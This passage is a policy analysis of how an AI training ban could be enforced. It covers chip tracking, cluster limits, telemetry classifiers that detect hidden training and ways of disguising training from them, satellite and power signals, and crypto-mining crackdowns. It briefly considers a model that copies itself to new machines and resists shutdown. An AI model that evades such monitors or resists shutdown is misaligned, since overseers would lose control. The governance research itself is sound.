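Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), compute per dollar has grown about 1.5× a year for six decades. If g is 3, the cost of training a given model therefore falls 4.5× a year. Even if algorithmic progress stopped, the computing power of 16 H100s, worth $500,000 in 2025, would fall to the price of a $2,000 home computer in about 14 years. A thirty-year ban would therefore have to slow progress in chips as well as algorithms. MIRI's draft would restrict research on better AI chips, but gaming graphics cards also do the kind of arithmetic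 that training needs.

Chips also accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other, while the compute available to each doubles every six months. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the frozen frontier. After two years it would need only 5.74 months. This leaves each country less time to respond to cheating by the other, so deterrence takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. Gan presents the numbers as illustrative, and the model leaves out one of MIRI's remedies, a limit on annual AI chip production worldwide.

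### How many places to search

Reliable public counts of small clusters do not seem to exist, but the number of chips gives a rough upper limit. Scher and colleagues cite an industry report that Nvidia shipped about 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023. Those chips could fill at most 376 clusters of 10,000 chips, 3,760 clusters of 1,000, 37,600 server rooms of 100, or 3.76 million workstations with one chip each.

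The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Covering every cluster of 1,000 chips might mean monitoring about five times as many sites, and covering every cluster of 100 chips more than fifty times as many.

The true counts could be higher than these ceilings because Nvidia has sold many more chips since 2023, or lower because not all of the 2023 chips were as fast as an H100. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett notes, so there are far fewer small clusters than the chips could fill. That concentration helps less than it seems to, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Barnett adds that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

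Gaming computers would come next. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's computing capacity by the draft's measure. At g = 3, it would be fast enough a year after a single H100 was, though it has much less memory. There are at least tens of millions of gaming computers, and no register lists their owners.

### The required interception rate

The number of places matters because it affects how many people try. Suppose that n people attempt forbidden training in some period and that the authorities stop each attempt with probability p. The expected number of successes is n × (1 − p). If society will tolerate at most e expected successes, then

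p = 1 − e/n.

If the authorities will tolerate an expected 0.1 successes in 100 attempts, or roughly a 10 per cent chance that at least one gets through, they need a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each attempt.

The next table assumes that one owner in 1,000 makes an attempt each year and that the number of owners equals the ceiling from the 2023 chips. These assumptions are arbitrary, but the table shows how the requirement grows.

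| Smallest cluster that matters | Typical place | Possible clusters | Attempts a year | Required interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Large data centre | 376 | 0.4 | 73% |
| 1,000 chips | Smaller data centre | 3,760 | 4 | 97% |
| 100 chips | Server room | 37,600 | 38 | 99.7% |
| 16 chips | A few servers | 235,000 | 235 | 99.96% |
| 1 chip | Workstation | 3.76 million | 3,760 | 99.997% |

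With 30 million gaming computers, the same assumption gives 30,000 attempts and a required rate of 99.9997 per cent.

The formula covers only one period. With 100 attempts a year over a thirty-year ban, the authorities would have to stop about 99.997 per cent of them to keep the expected total at 0.1 successes.

Deterrence reduces the number of attempts, but it barely changes the share that the authorities must stop. If heavy penalties cut the attempts from 100 to 50, the authorities would still have to stop 99.8 per cent of them. Independent checks help more, since three checks that each catch 90 per cent of attempts would together catch 99.9 per cent if their failures were unrelated. In practice the checks would often fail together, because somebody who bought smuggled chips for cash would be missing from both the sales records and the register of clusters.

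These rates are probably unachievable for workstations and home computers, unless very few owners try or most successful runs are harmless. A system sensitive enough to come close to them would also wrongly flag many innocent people.

### Barnett's closing window

Peter Barnett works at MIRI and helped draft the treaty. In *The Closing Window* he asks how governments that have not yet decided to restrain AI could lose the ability to do so. He lists 15 ways this could happen and judges how reversible each one is.

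Barnett considers four of these developments reversible, including AI companies' political influence and states' refusal to accept international verification. He rates six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips. He calls the remaining five almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new kinds of AI that need less training compute, and the development, public release or autonomous spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. This is Bostrom's point that people cannot un-invent things, applied to training methods.

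Several of these developments make others worse. Better algorithms do more harm when many chips are untracked, because more people can use them without being noticed. Failed restrictions on research can lead to better algorithms and to training methods that work across scattered machines. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if progress let a single consumer graphics chip train a catastrophically dangerous model. Based on the table of dates above, reaching that point could take a few years or most of a century.

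He argues that governments should act early because nobody would recognise the point of no return until it had passed. His proposals include tracking existing chips, building location reporting into new ones, and steering small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it. He considers the burden relatively small. That seems fair for the largest companies, which already run chips in known places, but universities and small firms would lose some independence even if governments never decided on a ban.

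Barnett's ratings are one person's judgements, and he supports the ban whose feasibility he is assessing. He gives no dates or probabilities. His case for acting early is strongest for the chip supply chain, which is still fairly easy to monitor because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. It is weaker for algorithmic progress, which his proposals would do little to slow before a ban.

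### When a dangerous model already exists

Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, the authorities must police inference as well, and the scaling rule no longer helps them. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The parameters of the largest openly released models take up about 1 TB, which fits on a portable drive. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, has almost 1.3 TB of memory and could probably run such a model. If a dangerous model leaked, the smallest cluster worth watching would immediately fall from 10,000 or 100,000 chips to 16 or fewer. At g = 3, algorithmic progress would take six to eight years to lower it that far.

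Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because its developer could not prove that no copies remained. Frontier training runs keep many copies of the parameters on different chips and save versions along the way. Somebody might also extract the parameters from supposedly secure hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett therefore thinks that creating a dangerous model should trigger monitoring of the developer's inference and continued surveillance to ensure that nobody smuggles the parameters out. He admits that even this could come too late.

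If the model spread further, inspectors would have to look for forbidden uses, such as weapons development or AI research, or confirm that every chip was running an approved model. Either way, they would need to know what small clusters were computing. They would also have much less time, because somebody with a copy of a finished model can start using it the day they get it. The n in the interception formula would include anybody with a copy, a suitable machine and a harmful purpose, whether or not they knew how to train a model.

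It is less clear how much harm a small cluster could do, since it could run only a few copies of a model at once, or one copy slowly. Barnett allows that a model that is dangerous only when it spends a great deal of computation on each answer might need a large cluster that inspectors were already watching. A model that can do AI research is a bigger worry, because even modest use of it might produce cheaper training methods and so raise g for everybody who obtained them. Barnett doubts that even the extreme countermeasures in a RAND report, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet, would be enough against a model that could copy itself to new machines and resist being shut down.

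Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is more than a year old, and Tadepalli notes that AI companies now report that using their own models speeds up their research. Anyone designing a ban would have to reassess this when it took effect, because the answer determines whether inspectors can start with large data centres or must check every cluster that can run a stolen model from the outset.

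## Tracking chips and the companies that rent them out

Inspectors can only check clusters they know about, so enforcing a ban would start with tracking the chips. The authorities would record each AI chip at the factory, register later sales, gather the larger clusters into declared sites, inspect those sites and check what the chips there compute. Each step relies on the ones before it, so a chip that disappears between the factory and its first owner never reaches a declared site, and nobody checks what it runs.

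| Step | Whom it covers | What the authorities collect | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording at the factory | Chip designers, factories, server makers | Serial number, model and first buyer | Chips sold before recording began |
| Registering sales and transfers | Sellers, buyers, owners who resell | Current owner and address | Any size, if an owner lies or vanishes |
| Gathering clusters into declared sites | Owners of large clusters | Inventory of each site | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory |
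| Inspecting the sites | Site operators | Chip counts, power use, network traffic | Roughly 100 to 1,000 chips, for lack of inspectors |
| Checking what the chips run | Operators and their customers | Sensor readings, job records, identities | Undeclared sites of any size |

### From the factory to the buyer

Factory records are the easiest part, because few factories make advanced chips and the records work as well for one chip as for a thousand. Serial numbers are enough if owners are honest, but to stop dishonest owners from passing off one chip as another, each chip needs an identity that nobody can copy, such as a secret key that the manufacturer stores inside it and the chip uses to sign messages. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, uses cryptographic proof of identity for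 Nvidia's two newest generations of chip but not for the generation that includes the H100. Factory records would miss the millions of chips already in use, so MIRI's draft also requires states to search for existing clusters.

Chips mostly go missing after the first sale. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and that the server maker Gigabyte confirmed it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte's sales record was accurate, but it did not show that the chips had ended up in Shanghai.

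The office of US Senator Mike Rounds cites at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At $30,000 a chip, $100 million would buy up to 3,300 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in less than four days. So sales controls can fail for clusters far larger than a server room. This smuggling happened under export controls alone. A ban would add a register of transfers, with a duty to report each resale and to prove that worn-out chips had been destroyed. Rounds's bill, which the Senate has passed, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines.

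### Location checks and chip licences

Timing a signal can test an owner's claim about where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long that took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of t milliseconds means the chip is at most 100 × t kilometres away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai would take at least about 37 milliseconds to answer.

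An owner can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. The method fails if somebody extracts the key, and slow or indirect network connections can make a chip look suspicious even when it is where it should be. The method can show that a chip has probably stayed in Malaysia, which is what export controls need, but not whether 17 chips are in the same room, which MIRI's cluster rule depends on. For a ban, its main use would be to keep the register accurate.

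Deployment is at an early stage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates chips' locations from network delay and other readings, but customers install it themselves, and Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from all of them. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software mandatory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about 3 per cent of what Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how audits will check locations.

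Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would have the US Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that, as of 4 December, lawmakers had cleared the Act for the annual defence bill but had not yet passed that bill. The industry's trade association had called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could do it, according to an MIT Technology Review interview relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. A ban would also have to cover chips that never leave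 the United States, which the Act does not.

Time-limited licences are a stronger measure. A chip's built-in software would check for a digitally signed permit, valid for a set period or amount of computation, and would stop or slow the chip when the permit ran out. The owner would have to apply for another, presumably after proving where the chip was. A smuggled chip would stop working without anybody having to find it, so licensing could in principle control even a single chip, which no inspection scheme can do.

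Licensing remains a proposal. Nvidia's monitoring software cannot disable a chip, and Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia left this ability out to head off fears of back doors and kill switches. Those fears would be a serious obstacle to a treaty, since whoever issued the permits could switch off another country's computers. The US and China would probably need to control the permit system jointly. Chips already sold would need new built-in software, which their owners could refuse to install, and the lock would have to withstand years of tampering by people with physical access to the chip.

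### Declared sites and the memory limit

MIRI originally defined the clusters that owners must declare only by computing speed and how the chips were connected. In April 2026 it added a limit on memory because of low-communication training, which spreads a run over distant machines that exchange data rarely enough to use ordinary internet connections. In the underlying research, MIRI's Robi Rahman simulated such runs and found that developers could spread frontier-scale training over sites that each stay below the reporting threshold, at an unappealing but not prohibitive cost, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers.

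The original definition already covered chips "networked to perform workloads together", so a training run split across small sets of chips was illegal from the start. But an inspector who found one small set could not easily prove that it was part of a larger network.

Under the amended definition, an owner must declare any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the total for 16 H100s. Memory matters because it limits how large a model a site can train without slowing down badly, and newer chips often have more of it for the same speed. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. An owner could keep 16 H200s undeclared under the speed limit alone, but the memory limit reduces that to nine.

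The change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forces the violator to use five times as many sites, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A rich violator could still pay double, so MIRI's claim that this closes the loophole seems too strong. The larger number of sites probably matters more than the cost, because each site needs people to set it up and maintain it, any of whom might report it, and an inspector who finds one site might be able to trace the others.

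MIRI also assumes that states would have found nearly all existing chips when the agreement began, which the smuggling cases make doubtful. Rahman's simulator extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so its cost estimates could be too high or too low.

The amendment would also burden honest owners. A university laboratory with ten H200s would have been exempt under the old definition but would now have to hand them over to a monitored site.

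### Inspecting the sites

Inspectors at a declared site start by counting the chips, but the count shows only what was there that day. The March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act allowed "periodic on-site audits" as one way to secure exported chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise owners can move things before the auditors arrive. This seems right, but MIRI's draft allows so few challenge inspections that inspectors would have to rely mostly on routine visits.

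Routine visits become impractical at some size between a large data centre and a server room. If the world had 37,600 server rooms of 100 chips, visiting each one quarterly would mean about 410 inspections a day. A hundred H100s can finish a banned run in four months, so inspectors would visit many violators only once during the run. Below that size, inspectors would need to leave instruments on site.

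Some of the tools under development are meant for countries that do not trust each other. According to MIRI's summary, Naci Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping every cable that carries data into or out of a facility. A device whose design both sides know would compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, of all the data that passed through and send a copy of the hash off-site. Auditors would never see the data, but they could later ask the owner to send the same inputs again and check that the hashes matched. This would make it hard to carry the results of a secret run out of the building.

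In a separate paper, Cankaya shows that inspectors can exactly reproduce a running model's outputs if they know how its owner set up the hardware and software. Small variations between chips had previously suggested that auditors would have to accept an approximate match, which leaves room to hide information. Both methods require the owner to accept equipment or disclose details, which a large company can manage but a firm with 20 chips might find a heavy burden.

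### Telling training from other work

A site can hold exactly the chips its owner declared and still use them for a forbidden run. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) of the University of Virginia tested whether a monitor could notice this without reading anybody's code or data. They took nine readings a second that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Collecting them does not measurably slow the chip.

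Training leaves traces in these readings because it takes more computation than inference. Both pass data forward through the model, but training then goes backward through it to work out how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of data. A violator can spread that energy use over a longer period, but can reduce the total only by training less.

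A single power reading is not enough to identify training. On a standard measure that compares computation with memory traffic, 101 of 286 non-training jobs fell within the range typical of training. Rahman and Tajdari therefore looked for patterns over time, such as how regularly power rises and falls and whether memory use changes with it.

Researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop graphics card to Nvidia's B200 server chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that the researchers had disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and used them to train a random forest, a program in which many decision trees vote on the answer. On runs left out of its training data, it classified 98.2 per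 cent of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the others as training.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier against attempts to disguise training. In each of five rounds they invented new ways to hide it, then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on. Against disguises it had never seen, which is a fairer test, it detected at least 90 per cent of the disguised training in 15 of 20 families of disguise. For training spread over several chips in one machine, it detected at least 99.6 per cent. It did worst, at 43 per cent, against one family that the researchers designed after studying the classifier's inner workings. A government could try to prevent such study by keeping its classifier secret, but over thirty years somebody would probably leak it.

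This is good evidence that a monitor can recognise training on a known machine with little overhead. It is weaker evidence about data centres, since no machine in the study had more than eight chips. The researchers expect larger clusters to be easier to classify, because training on many chips involves distinctive communication, but they did not test any. They also tested only Nvidia chips released since 2020, and data centres run a wider variety of work than the study covered.

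The most important limitation is that the results assume the owner cannot falsify the readings. Somebody who controls the machine's software could report false numbers. Preventing that takes a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into the chip that would protect the sensors, sign the readings and stop the owner from replacing the monitoring program. Rahman and Tajdari treat building one as the next problem to solve.

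Even a classifier that detected training perfectly would not be enough to identify illegal runs, because small training runs would stay legal. To enforce a limit on total computation, the monitor would have to run continuously, add up each chip's hours of training and multiply them by the chip's speed.

A chip doing legitimate work all day produces 2,880 windows, of which about 90 would be mistaken for training at the measured rate. The average doesn't show how those errors are distributed. If they were scattered at random, a regulator could ignore them and react only to a long unbroken series, but if they came mostly from a few legitimate programs that resemble training, the users of those programs would look suspicious every day.

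### What cloud companies can see

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which already know a good deal about their customers. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), these companies record the hardware each customer reserves and for how long, along with network traffic and energy use, and some also record how busy each chip is. They have customers' names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses, but they do not look at customers' code or data.

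Seferis and Fist use these records to look for compute structuring, in which a developer splits one large run into several jobs that each stay under a reporting threshold. The name comes from structuring in finance, where people break up large transactions for the same reason. Their method has two stages:

- The cloud company compares each job's total computation, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with preset limits. If all three are over the limit, it labels the job as training. If only one or two are, it labels the job as potentially training.
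- It then adds up the flagged jobs of each customer, including jobs that run one after another and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the combined computation or speed is over the legal limit, the customer gets an inspection.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training job would not help a customer much, because the customer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs. They have not tested the method on real cloud records, and they acknowledge that it would fail if a training run could be split into parts that exchange almost no data.

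The method was designed for rules on the largest models and would be harder to use for a ban. Its first stage has to screen at a much lower threshold than the legal one, or it would miss training runs split into smaller jobs. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest screening jobs from 10^24. The same ratio applied to the 10^22 threshold in MIRI's draft gives 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 reaches in 28 hours. Nearly everyone who rented an AI chip for more than a day would then be under review.

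Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier run, so sharing records among them is manageable. Many more companies can rent out a hundred chips. Adding up each customer's jobs across them would require a shared customer register that identifies the owners behind each company name. Chip smugglers have already used shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware's account of an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS.

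Their definition of success is also a problem. They count a method as effectively safe if it forces a violator to take three years or more to train a model, because the rest of the field will have advanced by then. Under a ban the field would not advance, so a model trained in secret over three years could be the most capable in the world.

Governments have begun to require customer checks, though for a different purpose. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access to advanced chips by companies based in China and certain other countries. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will give such companies more than a set amount of computing power, about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule counts linked data centres together, much as Seferis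 and Fist would add up linked jobs. Suppliers are expected to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If a data centre will not provide enough information, the Commerce Department presumes that the supplier knows of a violation (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

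The rule shows that a government can use its control of the chip supply to impose customer checks on foreign data centres. It is far too loose to enforce a ban, since 750 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days, and it mostly covers who the customer is, not what they compute. It also may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale notes that the department had asked Congress for a law giving it this power, and Congress has not passed one.

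### Registering gaming cards

Rahman and Tajdari note that proposals for governing AI chips generally leave out consumer hardware. The memory limit hardly changes this, because the roughly 48 Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming cards needed to match the speed of 16 H100s hold 1,152 GB in total, which is under the limit. If dangerous training became possible on a few such cards, governments would have to decide whether to register them.

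Buyers of graphics cards would have to show identification and accept a record linking them to the card. They would have to report selling it, giving it away, moving house with it or throwing it out. People who already owned one would have to register it. Car owners follow similar rules, but a car has a number plate and is driven on public roads, where the police can see whether it is registered. A graphics card sits inside a computer in somebody's home, and the police would have to enter the home to find an unregistered one.

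Most of the work would come from honest mistakes. If there were 30 million registered cards and the owners of 1 per cent of them forgot each year to report a sale or a breakage, the authorities would have 300,000 missing cards to explain, or more than 800 a day. Any of these might be in use for illicit training. If the authorities ignored most of them, the register would do little to stop a determined violator. Following them up would mean questioning, and sometimes searching, people who had thrown away an old computer.

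A register would also not record what the cards were doing. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked on the three consumer cards they tested, so recognising training on a home computer is probably feasible. But the computer's owner could falsify the readings, so monitoring would need hardware that the owner couldn't alter and that constantly reported from inside the home. The monitoring would also flag hobbyists' legal training.

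A much lighter rule would require shops to report bulk purchases. Hardly anyone buys 48 gaming cards for personal use, so the rule would not affect ordinary buyers, but it would make a large cluster harder to assemble from consumer parts. It would become less useful as training required fewer cards, and almost useless once two or three were enough.

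## Electricity use and internet traffic as signs of hidden training

An unregistered AI chip still uses electricity and gives off heat, and it sends data over the internet if it works with chips at other sites. The authorities could search for these signs where sales records fail to reveal the chips. The signs weaken as clusters shrink, and their value for enforcing a ban depends on whether they remain noticeable in the smallest clusters that could complete a banned run.

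Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing a ban into tracking new chips, controlling the chips at declared sites, and finding hidden ones. As dangerous training comes to need less compute, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are far more of those to check.

### From a small city to a dehumidifier

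A data centre needs about 1 kW for each H100 chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, so 100,000 of them draw about 100 MW, as much as 100,000 American homes. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* put xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis at 350 MW and compared the largest planned sites with aluminium smelters that use 1.2 to 1.6 GW. Power on this scale normally arrives through overhead transmission lines. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that burying the lines would cost much more and the digging would be hard to hide.

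Ten thousand chips draw about 10 MW, which an operator could generate on site. If Anyone Builds It estimates that the diesel generators at Cheyenne Mountain, an American military bunker, could probably power about that many chips using roughly one tank truck of fuel a day. The fuel estimate may be a little low, since generating 10 MW takes about 60,000 litres of diesel a day and a large truck carries about 40,000. Whether anyone would notice the deliveries depends on how long they continue. Ten thousand H100s would need about 19 months and hundreds of truckloads of fuel to match the largest training runs of 2025. They could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in 28 hours, using two truckloads.

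Sixteen H100s fill two of Nvidia's eight-chip servers and draw about 20 kW at full load, as much as two or three electric cars on home chargers. A single gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, about as much as a dehumidifier.

### Where satellite images stop working

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW and may miss smaller ones. The main clue is the cooling equipment, which at 10 MW usually consists of rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the US, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building suggests a data centre.

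A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, and their cooling equipment looks like ordinary commercial air conditioning. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also show only the outside, and a government can close its airspace to them.

The 10 MW figure comes from a single program that Joshua Clymer wrote to find data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies probably have better images and more analysts than Clymer did. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the true limit could be lower.

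Infrared images can add evidence that a site is running. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a building full of working chips may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. But they doubt that satellites could distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Images would therefore help inspectors decide which sites to visit but wouldn't prove a violation.

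Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect sites under rock or water to be hard to detect with either images or inspections. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could build an underwater site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have a failure about every half hour.

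An underwater site is easiest to catch during construction, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and investigators can track the ships that lay power cables. Once the site is running, its heat would show only in very shallow or calm water, though underwater microphones might help detect it. An underground site is easier to maintain than an underwater one and easier to hide during construction, but it may be easier to find once it is finished. Sensors can pick up vibration from its cooling equipment, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are useful for checking a suspected site but not for searching a whole country.

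### Electricity records and smart meters

A working cluster uses nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much more by day than by night. Utilities could search their records for customers with steady use.

A list of electricity customers drawing at least 10 MW would be manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, and the list would also include some cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. With a 1 MW threshold, it would include large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses. At 100 kW, it would include many ordinary businesses with refrigeration or telecoms equipment, which belong to a class of customers numbering in the millions in the US alone.

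Combining electricity records with satellite images would shorten the list, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of power. But the records are available only if the utility cooperates, and they don't cover anyone who generates their own electricity.

Smart meters, which record electricity use every 15 or 30 minutes and send it to the utility, make it possible to search homes for hidden training too. Sixteen H100s in a house would be conspicuous because they would use about 480 kWh a day, about 16 times as much as an average American home. Two or three charging electric cars can draw as much power, but only until their batteries are full, and a car driven 60 kilometres a day needs only about 11 kWh a day. The GPUs' steady 20 kW draw would be unremarkable in a workshop or a small office building, however.

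A gaming card that trains all day also uses about 11 kWh. A meter could distinguish it from a charging car, because the card draws a little power constantly and the car draws a lot for an hour or two. It could not reliably distinguish the card from a dehumidifier, a heated aquarium or a home server, or from the same card rendering a film. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relied on frequent readings from inside the chip, whereas a household meter gives one total for the whole house every quarter of an hour or so. US courts have treated both frequent smart-meter readings and thermal imaging of a house as searches, so police there would also need legal grounds to look.

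| Cluster | Power | Similar load | Satellite images | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 100,000 American homes | Show it, unless it is underground or underwater | Few customers are as large |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | A paper mill | Usually show it | Give a manageable list of suspects |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | A large hospital | May miss it | Mix it with hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
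| 100 H100s | 100 kW | A business with a lot of refrigeration | Show nothing distinctive | Mix it with a very large number of businesses |
| 16 H100s | 20 kW | Two or three cars charging all day | Show nothing distinctive | Reveal it in a home but not in a business |
| One gaming card | 0.45 kW | A dehumidifier | Show nothing | Show nothing distinctive |

Clusters of 100 to 1,000 H100s could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in four months or less, and neither satellites nor electricity records would reliably reveal them.

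### What the search for illicit miners found

The search for illicit cryptocurrency mining is the closest thing to a test of these methods. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialised computers day and night to solve numerical puzzles. From the outside, these machines resemble AI chips because both draw steady power and give off heat. Iranian figures imply that each machine draws about 3 kW, as much as three H100s.

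China did 69.3 per cent of the world's Bitcoin mining in early 2020, according to University of Cambridge estimates in Fortune (2021). After China banned mining in 2021, its estimated share fell to zero. *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) reports that it was back to 21 per cent by December 2021. Cambridge Judge Business School thinks a significant share of miners had probably kept working and hidden their location, so at least part of the fall to zero was probably a failure of measurement.

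*Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, a Reuters report on LexisNexis, puts China's share of Bitcoin mining at 14 per cent at the end of October 2025, the third largest in the world. CryptoQuant estimated 15 to 20 per cent, according to Unlock Blockchain. Figures in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) imply that 14 per cent of the network uses about 2 GW, the same as 2 million H100s. The Chinese state could very likely find much of that if it tried. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) reports that the mining is concentrated in provinces with cheap electricity and spare data-centre capacity, so local tolerance may explain the return better than concealment. A decades-long ban on AI training would face the same risk that officials stop caring.

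Malaysia's national utility identified 13,827 premises that stole power for cryptocurrency mining between 2020 and August 2025, costing 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The utility responded with smart-meter monitoring and a database of suspects. The deputy home minister told parliament that the authorities had seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids and arrested 629 people between 2022 and May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026).

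An average raid therefore found about 25 machines, which would draw roughly 80 kW, so the Malaysian police do find sites far too small for satellites to detect. But they made only about one arrest for every five raids. Some sites were empty, including five premises where officials seized 349 machines in 2022 (Energy Commission, *ST Seizes Bitcoin Machines Worth Over RM2 Million*, 2022). Some tips came from the public instead of from meters. In the state of Perlis, police found 259 machines after people reported disruptions to their power supply (Bernama, *Police Bust Illegal Bitcoin Mining, Seize Equipment Worth Nearly RM1 Mln*, 2026).

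The raids do not seem to have solved the problem. In May 2026 a deputy energy minister said that the losses were 700 million ringgit a year and that officials had found mining in homes as well as businesses (Malay Mail 2026). Based on the utility's earlier figures, the losses were about 800 million a year. In the state of Melaka, detected cases rose from 30 in 2024 to 85 in 2025 (Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026)), which could mean more mining or better detection.

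Iran subsidises electricity, which makes cryptocurrency mining there very profitable. In 2021, 85 per cent of its mining was unlicensed, and Fortune reported that the government had enlisted spies to find machines in places from homes to mosques. Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* reports that by March 2025 the authorities had seized 240,000 machines, which had used about 800 MW. It also cites an estimate by an official at the national grid company that another 700,000 were still running, which would mean the authorities had found about a quarter of the machines.

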